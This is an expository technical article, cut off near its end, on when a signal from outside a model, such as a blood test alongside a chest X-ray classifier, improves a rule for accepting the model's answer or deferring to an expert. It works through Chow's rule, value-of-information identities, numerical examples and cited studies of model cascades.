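# When an Outside Signal About Correctness Improves a Gating or Deferral Rule

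## Gates, deferral and signals from outside the model

In machine learning, a gate is a rule for deciding, case by case, whether to use a model's answer or send the case to a person, another model or a cautious default. Gates exist because a standard model answers every input, including those it is likely to get wrong. Research on such rules goes back to the 1950s. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys this research, which is also called selective classification or learning to defer. The gate usually works from the same input as the model, but some cases come with evidence that the model never received.

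Suppose a hospital runs a classifier that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis and returns yes or no. The patients also have a blood test, whose result goes into their file but not into the classifier. Sometimes the classifier returns "no" when the blood test points to infection. A doctor can read any X-ray in the classifier's place, but her time costs money and she makes mistakes too. The hospital needs a rule for choosing which X-rays she reads, and has to decide whether that rule should take the blood test into account.

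The input, X, is everything the model receives about a case (here, the film), and the model computes its prediction from X. Correctness, C, is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody knows C when the gate has to act, though the hospital may learn it weeks later from a sputum culture. The side signal, Z, is evidence about correctness that is available at decision time but is not part of X. In the X-ray case, Z records whether the blood test agrees with the classifier's answer. The gate either accepts the answer or abstains, and an abstention is a deferral if someone or something else then takes the case. Each deferral carries a penalty c, measured in units of one wrong answer, so at c = 0.2 five deferrals are as bad as one error.

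### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, put weights on errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. The resulting rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x:

e(x) = P(C = 0 | X = x)

Accepting the answer on input x has an expected loss of e(x), and deferring has a loss of c for every x. The gate's expected loss is an average over inputs, and its choice on one input doesn't affect the loss on another, so the best gate takes the action with the lower expected loss on each input. It accepts when e(x) < c, defers when e(x) > c, and can do either when they are equal. The lowest expected loss any gate can achieve using X alone is therefore E[min(e(X), c)].

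Suppose c = 0.2 and there are a thousand cases, 800 with an error probability of 0.05 and 200 with an error probability of 0.35. Accepting every case produces 40 + 70 = 110 expected errors, a loss of 0.11 per case. Deferring every case gives a loss of 0.2 per case. Chow's rule accepts the 800 and defers the 200, so its total loss is 40 from expected errors plus 200 × 0.2 = 40 from deferrals, or 0.08 per case.

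The rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class version with the same c = 0.2, where the classifier answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. The decision is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. For the same reason, a side signal changes the decision only if it moves the error probability across c.

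Many organisations have no set penalty per deferral but do have a limit on deferrals, such as a clinic whose one radiologist can read fifty films a day. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with the optimal rule for both a limit and a fixed penalty. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways of setting the problem: apply a penalty for each rejection, accept as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among them under a cap, or minimise that error rate while accepting at least a given share. They prove that all three lead to a threshold on the conditional risk, with a random choice, where needed, for cases exactly at the threshold. The threshold form also holds for any fixed model, however poor, which matters here because the hospital did not build its classifier and cannot retrain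 it.

The constant cost c is more of an idealisation. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, let the cost of deferring depend on the case and the expert's answer, and recover the classic reject option by making that cost constant. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, study a cheap model backed by an expensive one, and count the second model's errors separately from the fee for running it. Their optimal rule defers when the second model's probability of being right exceeds the first's by more than the fee. If the second model has the same error probability q on every input and the fee is k, the rule defers when e(x) > q + k, which is Chow's rule with c = q + k. For example, if a doctor errs on 10% of cases, whichever ones she receives, and her reading costs a tenth as much as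 an error, then c = 0.2.

Real doctors make more errors on some cases than on others. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) compared nine physicians with a model that detects signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, on 414 chest X-rays. The physicians were right on 84.4% of the ordinary films and 70.2% of the difficult ones. Films counted as difficult if other physicians had disagreed about them, so part of the drop follows from the definition. The study also tested a gate in which the model read each film first and a physician took over if the model's probability of disease lay between 0.357 and 0.643. If those probabilities are accurate, this is Chow's rule with c = 0.357. The gate sent about 21% of the films to a physician. On those films the physicians' accuracy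 was 69.8% and the model's was 59.6%. A ten-point difference on a fifth of the films implies a gain of about two points overall, and overall accuracy did rise by about that much, from 84.7% for the model alone to 86.9%. The confidence intervals of the two overall figures overlap widely. On these averages, handing over the uncertain films reduces the total loss if the loss assigned to a physician's reading is less than about a tenth of the loss assigned to an error.

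### Measuring a confidence score

The hospital doesn't know e(x), so it has to work from a score, usually the model's own confidence. A score can be good in one respect and useless in another.

A score is calibrated if the model is right on a fraction t of the cases with score t. For example, the model should correctly read nine in ten films with a score of 0.9. Comparing one minus the score with a cost c makes sense only if the score is at least roughly calibrated.

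The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Coverage is the share of cases that the gate accepts. The accuracy-coverage curve plots accuracy on the accepted cases against coverage as the threshold loosens. When the gate accepts everything, the curve ends at the model's accuracy on all cases. A useful score keeps accuracy high for as long as possible as coverage increases.

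Scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping a gate tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right on 80% of cases, a score of 0.8 for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and the gate has no basis for choosing between cases. Correcting calibration with a strictly increasing transformation keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC and the whole accuracy-coverage curve stay the same. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, improved calibration on all three networks they tried but hardly moved the curve towards its ideal. Averaging five separately trained networks moved it most, because averaging can change the order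 of the cases.

The ideal in that comparison is an oracle that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the model is 80% accurate, the oracle makes no errors up to a coverage of 0.8. Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a real gate and this oracle into several parts. They call one part irreducible because the truth may not be predictable from the input. For example, two patients can have indistinguishable films although only one of them is ill, and no score computed from the films can separate them. But this part is irreducible only for a gate that is limited to the input X, since a blood test can separate the two patients.

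That is one of two reasons for rejecting a case. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the input lies in a region with ambiguous labels, from novelty rejection, where the region has little or no training data. A side signal may help with both. With an ambiguous film, it supplies information that the film lacks. With a novel film, such as one from a scanner absent from the training data, it may only compensate for a bad estimate of e(x), which more training films from that scanner could also have corrected.

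### Three gates, and two uses of a signal

An input-only gate can be any function of X alone, including one far better than a threshold on the model's confidence. A signal-only gate is a function of Z alone. In the X-ray case, it might defer exactly those films on which the blood test and the classifier disagree, regardless of how clear the film is. A joint gate may use both X and Z, so it could accept the classifier's prediction on a very clear film despite a mild conflict, and defer a murky film even when the blood test agrees. Chow's argument applies to all three gates if e(x) is replaced by the probability of error given the variables the gate may use, which is P(C = 0 | Z = z) for the signal-only gate and P(C = 0 | X = x, Z = z) for the joint gate.

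The blood test counts as Z only if the gate has the result when it decides. If only the doctor sees the result, after the deferral, it may make her more accurate, but the gate has to choose which films to defer without it. Mozannar and Sontag's setting allows for an expert with such private information, and that case needs separate treatment.

All three gates leave the model's answer as it is and decide only who handles the case. The hospital could instead use the blood test to change the answer. Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort*, did this with 1,392 adults in five countries who had had a cough for at least two weeks. They combined CAD4TB, a program that scores chest X-rays for tuberculosis, with blood tests that the program does not use. With cutoffs set so that each method caught 90%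 of the tuberculosis cases, the X-ray program alone correctly cleared 70.3% of the people without the disease. Counting a person as positive if either the program or a test of gene activity in the blood was positive raised this to 79.6%. Replacing the gene-activity test with C-reactive protein, a cheap marker of inflammation, gave 75.9%. The researchers chose the best pair of cutoffs using the same patients for whom they reported results, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

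Such results suggest that blood carries information about tuberculosis that the program's X-ray score lacks, but they do not measure how much a gate would gain. The combined scheme did not defer cases to a doctor. It used the blood result to override the film directly, and adding the gene-activity test raised the program's cutoff for a positive film from about 29 to about 50 on its scale of 100. *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays* (Bosman, Ayakaka and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for the same program and 0.80 for C-reactive protein in Lesotho and South Africa, but those numbers describe how well each test ranks sick people above healthy ones. A gate needs a ranking of correctly read films above misread ones, and a test could be good at the first and poor at the second if it failed on the same patients as the program.

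Routing and answering also have different costs. When Farzaneh and colleagues averaged the model's and the physician's ratings, with weights chosen to maximise accuracy, they reached 0.871, practically the same as the 0.869 from routing, but a physician had to read every film. Deferral may in turn be a waste of money when the signal is strong enough to overturn an answer. With two possible answers, good evidence that one is wrong is good evidence for the other, so the hospital could just switch. With a hundred, it usually can't, because knowing that the model is wrong does not reveal which of the other ninety-nine answers is right. A fair test of a gate therefore holds the model's answers fixed, so that the gate gets no credit for improvements that come from changing them.

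### The question in exact terms

The expected loss of a gate is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer plus c times the probability that it defers. Let L(X) be the lowest expected loss among all input-only gates, L(Z) the lowest among signal-only gates and L(X, Z) the lowest among joint gates. The value of the signal is the difference

V = L(X) − L(X, Z)

V cannot be negative, since a joint gate can ignore Z. The question is when V is strictly positive, meaning that some gate that uses Z has a lower expected loss than every function of X. L(Z) may be higher or lower than L(X), depending on which source is more informative at the given cost. If L(X, Z) is lower than both, the two sources are complementary.

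"Every function of X" is a demanding standard. Suppose the hospital defers films on which the classifier's confidence is low, then adds the blood test to the rule and finds that its total loss falls. This shows that adding the blood test improves on using the confidence score alone. But a better score computed from the same films might have reduced the loss as much without the blood test, in which case V could still be zero.

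## When an outside signal lowers the risk of the best input-only gate

V is positive when the signal splits films that an input-only gate has to treat alike into some worth accepting and some worth deferring. To make this exact, write e(x, z) for P(C = 0 | X = x, Z = z), the error probability given both the film and the blood result. With Chow's rule for both gates,

V = E[min(e(X), c)] − E[min(e(X, Z), c)]

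### The condition for a strict gain

Consider all patients whose film is x. Their blood results differ, so e(x, Z) varies from patient to patient, but its average over them is e(x). The function min(t, c) rises with t up to c and is flat from there on, which makes it concave. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so

E[min(e(x, Z), c) | X = x] ≤ min(e(x), c)

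Averaging both sides over the inputs gives L(X, Z) ≤ L(X).

To find the size of the gap, define two averages for each film:

A(x) = E[max(e(x, Z) − c, 0) | X = x]

B(x) = E[max(c − e(x, Z), 0) | X = x]

A(x) is the average amount by which the error probability exceeds c, with patients below c counting as zero. B(x) is the average amount by which it falls short of c. A gate that accepts every film x has a loss of e(x). The joint gate improves on that by A(x), because it defers the patients whose error probability is above c and saves the excess on each of them. A gate that defers every film x has a loss of c, and the joint gate improves on that by B(x). The best input-only gate takes the better of these two actions, which leaves the joint gate with the smaller of the two savings:

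V = E[min(A(X), B(X))]

*Revelation Control* (Wang, 2026) proves this identity for any choice between two actions, so V is positive exactly when A(x) and B(x) are both positive on a set of inputs with positive probability. For those inputs, some blood results must put the error probability below c and others above it.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove a more general result that covers any number of actions. They define a person's confidence set as all the beliefs at which her currently optimal actions would stay optimal, and show that information has positive value if and only if it has some chance of moving her belief outside this set. Their example has two states of the world and three sensible actions, which pay 3 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 2.5 in the two states. The middle action is best while the probability of the second state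 is between 1/3 and 4/5, so someone who starts at 1/2 gains nothing from a report that will move her to either 0.4 or 0.75. For a film with e(x) below c, the confidence set runs from 0 to c, and A(x) is the average amount by which the blood result takes the error probability above c.

A signal can therefore be informative and still have no value, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) also points out. If Z carried no information about C beyond what X provides, e(x, Z) would equal e(x) for every patient and V would be zero, so a gain requires positive mutual information between Z and C given X. But this isn't sufficient, because for each patient e(x, Z) may stay on the same side of c whatever value Z takes.

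Even a perfect signal has limited value. It would move each patient's error probability to 0 or 1, which makes A(x) = e(x)(1 − c) and B(x) = c(1 − e(x)). The smaller of these is largest when e(x) = c, where it equals c(1 − c). A signal can therefore help most on films for which accepting and deferring have nearly equal risk under Chow's rule. De Lara and Gossner likewise conclude that, for decisions in general, information is worth most to someone undecided between several actions.

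### The X-ray example in numbers

Suppose a deferral incurs a loss of c = 0.15 and the films fall into three equally common groups. The classifier misreads 5% of the clear films, 20% of the intermediate ones and 45% of the murky ones. The gate can distinguish the groups but not films within a group. The blood test "fires" when its result conflicts with the classifier's answer, which happens for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right answers in every group.

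The best input-only gate accepts the clear films and defers the rest. Its expected loss is (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.117.

Of 1,000 intermediate films, the classifier gets 200 wrong and 800 right. The test flags 160 of the wrong ones and 80 of the right ones, so 66.7% of the 240 flagged films are errors. Of the 760 films it doesn't flag, 40 (5.3%) are errors. The joint gate defers the flagged films because their error rate is above 15%, and accepts the rest because theirs is below it. The deferrals add a loss of 240 × 0.15 = 36 and the accepted errors add 40, for a total of 76, or 0.076 per film. Without the test, the gate would have deferred all 1,000 films, at a loss of 0.15 each.

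For a thousand clear films, the same calculation gives 135 on which the test fires (40 wrong and 95 right) and 10 errors among the rest. Deferring only those 135 gives a loss of 135 × 0.15 + 10 = 30.25 per thousand. For a thousand murky films, the test fires on 415. The other 585 include 90 errors, or 15.4%, which is still above c, so the gate defers all murky films whatever the blood test shows.

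| Films | Error rate | Error rate if the test fires | Error rate if it is silent | Input-only loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Intermediate | 20% | 66.7% | 5.3% | 0.150 | 0.076 |
| Murky | 45% | 86.7% | 15.4% | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| All | 23.3% | 70.9% | 6.3% | 0.117 | 0.085 |

The joint gate's loss is (0.03025 + 0.076 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.085, so V is 0.031, equivalent to about 31 errors per thousand films. None of this gain comes from the murky films, even though the test is most informative there, providing 0.40 bits of information about correctness per film, compared with 0.28 on an intermediate film and 0.09 on a clear one. With these firing rates, the test can change the decision only in groups with an error rate between 2.2% and 44.3%, and the murky group's error rate is just outside this range. A test that caught 81% of errors would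 also be of some use there.

A signal-only gate doesn't use the groups, so only the bottom row of the table applies. It defers when the test fires, because the error rate is then 70.9%, above c, and accepts otherwise, because the error rate is then 6.3%, below c. The test fires on 26.3% of all films and misses errors on 4.67% of all films, so the loss is 0.263 × 0.15 + 0.0467 = 0.086. This is close to the joint gate's loss because the two gates differ only on murky films where the test doesn't fire. The signal-only gate accepts these films at an error rate of 15.4%, while the joint gate defers them for a loss of 0.15 each.

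Now suppose the test fires on only 40% of wrong answers, and still on 10% of right ones.

- Per thousand clear films, it fires on 20 wrong and 95 right. The error rate among these is 17.4%, so the gate defers them and accepts the rest with 30 errors. The loss is 115 × 0.15 + 30 = 47.25.
- Per thousand intermediate films, it fires on 80 wrong and 80 right and stays silent on 840, of which 120 (14.3%) are errors. The gate accepts the silent ones, and the loss is 160 × 0.15 + 120 = 144.
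- Per thousand murky films, 270 of the 765 silent ones are errors, or 35.3%, so the gate defers everything. The loss is 150.

The joint gate's loss is now 0.114, and V has dropped to 0.003, so the weak test still helps slightly when combined with the film. It does not help the signal-only gate. Among all films the test does not flag, the error rate is 0.14 / 0.83 = 16.9%, which is above c, so the gate defers every film at a loss of 0.15. A hospital with no information about individual cases would also defer every film, because the overall error rate of 23.3% is above c.

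These values don't include the price of the test. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) defines the partial value of a data source as the further reduction in loss it gives someone who already has another source, and a source is worth buying only if the expected reduction exceeds its price. If the hospital had to order the blood test, the strong version would be worth ordering at any price equivalent to less than 0.031 errors per film. The hospital could also save a third of the expense by not ordering it for murky films.

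That saving requires knowing in advance where the signal will help, which can be difficult. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (Bi, Pinilla and Zhu, 2026) tested rules for choosing which chemical compounds to image again after a first set of cell images. Across 11,002 compounds, the predicted gain from more images correlated at only 0.09 with the gain measured later. The rule with the highest overall value would have re-imaged 96% of the library.

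The guarantee that V cannot be negative also assumes that the gate uses the signal optimally and may ignore it. Suppose a hospital protocol requires staff to defer every film on which the weak test fires and accept every other film. The loss is 0.17 × 0.15 + 0.14 = 0.166, which is worse than deferring everything and much worse than using the film alone. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more informative data can do harm when someone applies a fixed rule of their own to it. For a decision-maker who has a range of possible probabilities and judges each policy by its worst case, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that information has non-negative value as long as policies that ignore it remain available, and gives an example of a negative value when they do not.

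### When the signal alone beats the input

With the strong test, the signal-only gate (0.086) beats the best input-only gate (0.117). With the weak test it loses (0.150 against 0.117), although V is positive in both cases. The relation between the two comparisons is

L(X) − L(Z) = V − [L(Z) − L(X, Z)]

The term in brackets is how much the film lowers the risk of a gate that already has the blood test. A signal-only gate therefore beats the best input-only gate exactly when adding the signal to the input lowers the risk more than adding the input to the signal. With the strong test, adding the blood result to the film lowers the risk by 0.03125, while adding the film to the blood result lowers it by only 0.00075. With the weak test, the reductions are 0.003 and 0.036, respectively.

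If the signal-only gate has a lower loss than every input-only gate, V must be positive, because a joint gate can copy the signal-only gate. The converse is false, as the weak test shows. In the example, with false alarms fixed at 10%, a test that catches fewer than about 34% of errors adds nothing to a joint gate. A test that catches between about 34% and 65% adds value, but a gate that used it alone would have a higher loss than one that used the film alone. Above about 65%, the signal-only gate has the lower loss. So the blood test may still be worth adding even if a trial finds that a blood-test gate does worse than a film gate.

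### Ranking signals across costs

Which of the two gates has the lower loss also depends on the deferral penalty c. The signal-only gate with the strong blood test is better at c = 0.15, but the input-only gate is better at c = 0.06. At 0.06, even films with a silent test have an error rate above c (6.3%), so the signal-only gate defers everything and has a loss of 0.06. The input-only gate still accepts the clear films, so its loss is (0.05 + 0.06 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.057.

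Some pairs of signals do have the same ranking at every cost. One signal is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense if someone could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first, without knowing anything more about the case. The strong test is more informative than the weak one. If someone kept a random 49% of the strong test's alarms and added alarms in a random 6% of the cases where it raised none, the resulting signal would fire on 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, just like the weak test. Blackwell proved in 1953 that one signal's loss is no higher than another's in every decision problem if and only if it is more informative in his sense.

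One signal is at least as good as another for every deferral cost c exactly when it is at least as informative in Blackwell's sense. This holds even though a gate has only two actions and only c varies, because correctness has just two states, right and wrong. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) explains that, for two states, Blackwell's ordering is equivalent to the convex order, which compares how widely the two signals spread the resulting probabilities. One way to test for that order is to compare E[min(e, c)] under the two signals at every c between 0 and 1.

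Many pairs satisfy this in neither direction. One example uses the intermediate films, which have a 20% error rate, and two other blood tests. The specific test flags 60% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, while the sensitive test flags 95% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. The gate using the specific test defers 13.6% of the films and accepts errors on 8%, so its loss is 0.136c + 0.08. The gate using the sensitive test defers 43% and accepts errors on 1%, so its loss is 0.43c + 0.01. At c = 0.15 the sensitive test has the lower loss, 0.075 against 0.100. At c = 0.4 the specific test does, 0.134 against 0.182. The two losses are equal at about c = 0.24.

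No single score is enough for such a comparison. The sensitive test has the higher AUROC, 0.825 against 0.79, but it is the wrong choice for a hospital whose radiologists are expensive. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* likewise concludes that, in medical classification, no ranking holds in every context when neither source dominates, and that the threshold for intervening can determine which source is worth more.

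### When the expert makes mistakes too

If the doctor's error probability varies from case to case, a constant c no longer covers her mistakes. With q(x, z) for that probability and k for the fee alone, the rule for a pair of models becomes, for a joint gate, to defer when

e(x, z) > q(x, z) + k

The earlier derivation carries over if e(x, z) − q(x, z) takes the place of e(x, z) and k takes the place of c. A signal then has value when, for the same input, it puts the difference between the two error probabilities sometimes above the fee and sometimes below it. (An expert who has information that the gate cannot see raises further problems.)

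This changes which signals are useful. On intermediate films where the strong test fires, the classifier is wrong two times in three. If k is 0.05, deferral lowers the risk only if the doctor misreads fewer than about 62% of those films. If a patient's tuberculosis leaves no mark on the film, the doctor and the classifier could both miss it, and then a signal that detects the classifier's errors very well may be of little use. A signal that contains no information about the classifier can still help if it predicts when the doctor will be wrong.

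A common gate ignores q and defers whenever the first model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that this gate matches the best input-only rule at every deferral rate if ranking inputs by e(x) gives the same order as ranking them by e(x) − q(x). This condition holds, for example, if the second model has the same error probability on every input. It fails if the second model is a specialist, and the gate may then defer inputs on which that model is even worse than the first.

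One test of this used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first model was a small classifier trained on every class, and the second was a larger one trained on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the others. When the second model was trained on all the other pictures too, deferring based on the first model's confidence did about as well as a rule that compared the confidence of both models. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the comparison rule did much better because it deferred only dog pictures.

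The comparison rule has to run the second model on every picture, which deferring is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output probabilities, how much the second model would help. Deferring by this prediction also beat deferring by confidence, especially when the gate deferred few pictures. They found similar gains on CIFAR-100 when many classes were rare in training but common in testing, and when some classes had random labels, which left the second model no better than the first on those classes. The learned rule was less reliable when the second model had been trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, and one version fitted its training data closely but did poorly on new pictures.

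These learned rules depend only on the first model's output, so they are input-only gates. Their advantage over a confidence threshold measures how far such a threshold can fall short of L(X).

Confidence also has to be informative about errors. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model answered 600 held-out questions, and a slower reasoning model took over those where the fast model's confidence was lowest. This beat deferring at random only when the fast model's confidence was informative. It made no difference for two fast models, which were the most accurate of those not trained on the task. Another fast model, which was trained on the task, had informative confidence but was stronger than the reasoning model. Deferring by confidence beat random deferral for that model, but no deferral rate raised accuracy above what it achieved alone.

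Results on other tasks are just as uneven. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) passed low-confidence decisions in educational scoring from small language models to large ones. With the Claude models, this cut costs by 76% compared with always using the large model. With the Gemini models, chance-corrected agreement with the reference scores (kappa) was 0.026 lower than for the large model alone, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The study attributes this to an uninformative confidence signal. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) ran models in sequence to detect false statements in generated text. Deferring 20–30% of items from the first model worked best for three types of hallucination, but for another type every deferral rate tested lowered accuracy.

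### When confidence is a sufficient statistic

Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, define when a confidence score is enough for the best gating decision. Let J be everything the gate could use, and let Δ(j) be the expected loss of accepting minus the expected loss of deferring when J = j. A score β is sufficient if any two values of J with the same score have the same Δ. The best gate defers when Δ(j) is positive. If β is sufficient, a gate that uses only β can follow this rule, and no gate that uses the rest of J can do better. If Δ also never increases as β rises, the rule reduces to a single threshold on β.

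Now let J be the film and the blood result together. If the classifier's confidence is sufficient relative to this J, then V is zero, since confidence is a function of the film. But V can also be zero when confidence is not sufficient. Two patients with the same confidence might have a Δ of 0.1 and 0.3, which violates the definition of sufficiency, but the gate should still defer both because only the sign of Δ matters at a given cost. Wang's criterion captures this weaker requirement: extra information has no value exactly when some rule based on the coarser information is still optimal for someone who has the finer information.

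Charalampakos and colleagues used six language datasets to test whether a small model's confidence is sufficient for predicting the difference in correctness between it and a large model. They trained one predictor on confidence alone and another on confidence plus either an embedding of the input text or statistics of the small model's output. They then shuffled the added information among the cases to see how large an improvement could arise by chance. None of the improvements was significant at the 0.05 level, so they kept confidence as the only input to their gate.

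However, this test could not have given any other result. It used ten shuffles, and its p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real data, divided by eleven. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/11, or about 0.09. Many of the published p-values are lower than that, which the formula does not allow. Adding the text embedding reduced the mean squared error by between 16% and 46% in classifying sentiment, news topics and fake news, which is evidence against sufficiency on those three datasets. On the other three, it made the predictions slightly worse. Even the large reductions do not show that a gate would improve, because a better estimate of Δ may leave its sign unchanged. Any improvement would also come from a better input-only gate, not from an outside signal, because the embedding is computed from text the model already receives.

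### Accuracy and value in an EEG study

An experiment on human decisions shows that accuracy can be a misleading way to describe a side signal, although researchers often use it. Accuracy here means the share of cases in which the signal correctly indicates whether an answer is right. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality*, recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of 23 people who watched a simulated drone flight and had to classify objects as targets or non-targets. The person takes the place of the classifier. A decoder used only the activity from before the button press to predict whether each decision would be correct. Some sessions took place in simulated daylight (low workload) and others in dim light (high workload).

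| | Low workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 93.8% | 77.6% |
| Decoder's accuracy | 79.4% | 61.4% |
| Wrong decisions flagged | 12.3% | 46.3% |
| Right decisions flagged | about 14% | about 35% |

The low-workload decoder has much higher accuracy, at 79.4%, but it flagged right decisions slightly more often than wrong ones. Its accuracy is far above 50% (p < 0.000001), but people are right 94% of the time, so a decoder that called every decision correct would score about 94% and flag no errors. If the rates in the table apply to all decisions, the chance of an error was about 5.5% after a flag and 6.3% without one. A gate that deferred the flagged decisions would defer 14% of the cases and catch 12% of the errors, while deferring the same number of cases at random would catch about 14%.

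Under high workload, flagged decisions did have a higher error rate: the same calculation gives 27.6%, against 19.3% for the others. The decoder therefore helps a gate that has no other information if c lies between those two rates. It helps most when c equals the overall error rate of 22.5%, where it saves only about 0.019 of an error per decision. These figures are averages over participants at one cutoff on the decoder's output, and a different cutoff could do better or worse.

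Baker and colleagues blame the poor low-workload result on having too few errors to train the decoder on. They cannot tell whether the brain signal was absent or the decoder had too few examples, an estimation problem that affects other gates too. They also used the decoder's graded output to weight votes in simulated teams, and looked at trials on which the unweighted vote was nearly tied. With 16 members and a high workload, the weighted vote was right on 88% of these trials, compared with about 50% for the unweighted vote. Under low workload, the same weighting lowered accuracy towards 10% in teams of eight. Both results come from resampling the same small group of participants, who never worked together as teams.

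## What independence guarantees and what it does not

In the worked X-ray example, the strong blood test fires on 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, whether the film is clear or murky. One could therefore call the blood test "independent" of the film, which can mean at least three things here, with different consequences for V.

- Z is independent of X: the film is no help in predicting the blood result.
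- Z is independent of X given C: among films that the classifier read correctly, the film is no help in predicting the blood result, and the same holds among films that it misread.
- Z is independent of C given X: for someone who has the film, the blood result is no evidence about whether the classifier is right.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains conditional independence as meaning that one variable provides no information about another beyond what a third already provides. So if Z is independent of C given the input X, Z is redundant, and V is zero at every deferral cost.

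A signal can be independent of X, either outright or given C, without being redundant in this sense. *Bayes' Theorem under Conditional Independence* (2020) also warns students that neither kind of independence implies the other.

### A noisy copy and two coins

Suppose half of a clinic's films are clear and half are murky, and the classifier misreads 10% of the clear ones and 40% of the murky ones. An assistant notes whether each film is clear or murky. She is right 90% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the classifier. The classifier misreads 37% of the films she calls murky and 13% of those she calls clear, so her note predicts its errors quite well. But the note doesn't help a gate that has the film, because it only repeats, with some errors, what the film already shows. At c = 0.15, the gate's loss is 0.125 with or without the note. A gate that used the note alone would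 have a loss of 0.14.

Let X and Z be independent fair coin tosses, and let the model err exactly when they differ. The chance of an error is 50% given either X or Z alone, but the two together determine whether the model is right. At c = 0.15, the best input-only gate defers every case, for a loss of 0.15, while the joint gate defers only the half in which the tosses differ, for a loss of 0.075. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) uses the same construction to show that a signal that is useless alone can become very valuable once another is present. In practice, X might include which of two settings the classifier ran with, and Z might be which of two scanners took the film, if each setting works with only one of the scanners.

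| Signal | Independent of X | Independent of X given C | Independent of C given X | V at c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's note | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| Second coin | Yes | No | No | 0.075 |
| Strong blood test | No | Yes | No | 0.031 |

A hospital that screened candidate signals by their correlation with the classifier's errors would wrongly keep the assistant's note and wrongly discard the second coin.

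### What outright independence implies

A fully independent channel is a signal that is independent of X but correlated with correctness. Such a signal always carries information about C beyond what X provides. To prove it, suppose that it did not, so that Z were independent of C given X. Then for every film x and for both values k of C,

P(Z = z | X = x, C = k) = P(Z = z | X = x) = P(Z = z)

The first equality holds by supposition, and the second holds because Z and X are independent. Averaging the left-hand side over all films with C = k gives P(Z = z | C = k) = P(Z = z). Z would then be independent of C, which contradicts the definition of the channel.

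Mutual information gives a stronger version. The information that Z has about X and C together can be split up in two ways:

I(Z; X) + I(Z; C | X) = I(Z; C) + I(Z; X | C)

If Z is independent of X, then I(Z; X) = 0 and

I(Z; C | X) = I(Z; C) + I(Z; X | C)

A fully independent channel provides at least as much information about correctness to someone who has the input as to someone who doesn't. For the second coin, I(Z; C) is zero, so its whole contribution is the one bit from I(Z; X | C). The argument is symmetric in X and Z, so an informative input also adds information about correctness beyond what the channel provides.

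Assuming that a channel is fully independent therefore means assuming the informational part of complementarity. Experiments that generate Z independently of X make this assumption. One example is the synthetic test of prior-gated controllers, which act on a side signal when its confidence is high and otherwise use a fallback.

An independent signal still lowers the loss only if it moves the error probability across c. Suppose an alarm fires on a random half of the clear films and a random half of the murky ones. The error rate on clear films is 8% when the alarm fires and 2% when it doesn't, and on murky films the rates are 55% and 45%. This alarm is independent of the film and predicts errors, but at c = 0.15 the gate accepts every clear film and defers every murky one whether or not the alarm fires, so V is zero.

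Outright independence is also a strange property for a good error detector. The strong blood test fires on 26.3% of all films, but on only 13.5% of clear ones and 41.5% of murky ones, because the murky films contain more errors. An alarm that fired on 26.3% of the films in every group would catch at most 59% of the errors on murky films, since the classifier misreads 45% of those films. To still catch 80% of the errors on clear films, it would have to raise false alarms on 23.5% of the clear films that the classifier read correctly. A perfect signal, with Z = C, can be independent of X only if the classifier has the same error probability on every film.

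### Why the two idealisations exclude each other

Theoretical work on combining sources often assumes that the sources are independent, either outright or given the truth. For a gate, the truth is correctness, C, which has only two values. Z can therefore be independent of X both outright and given C only if at least one of them is uninformative about C.

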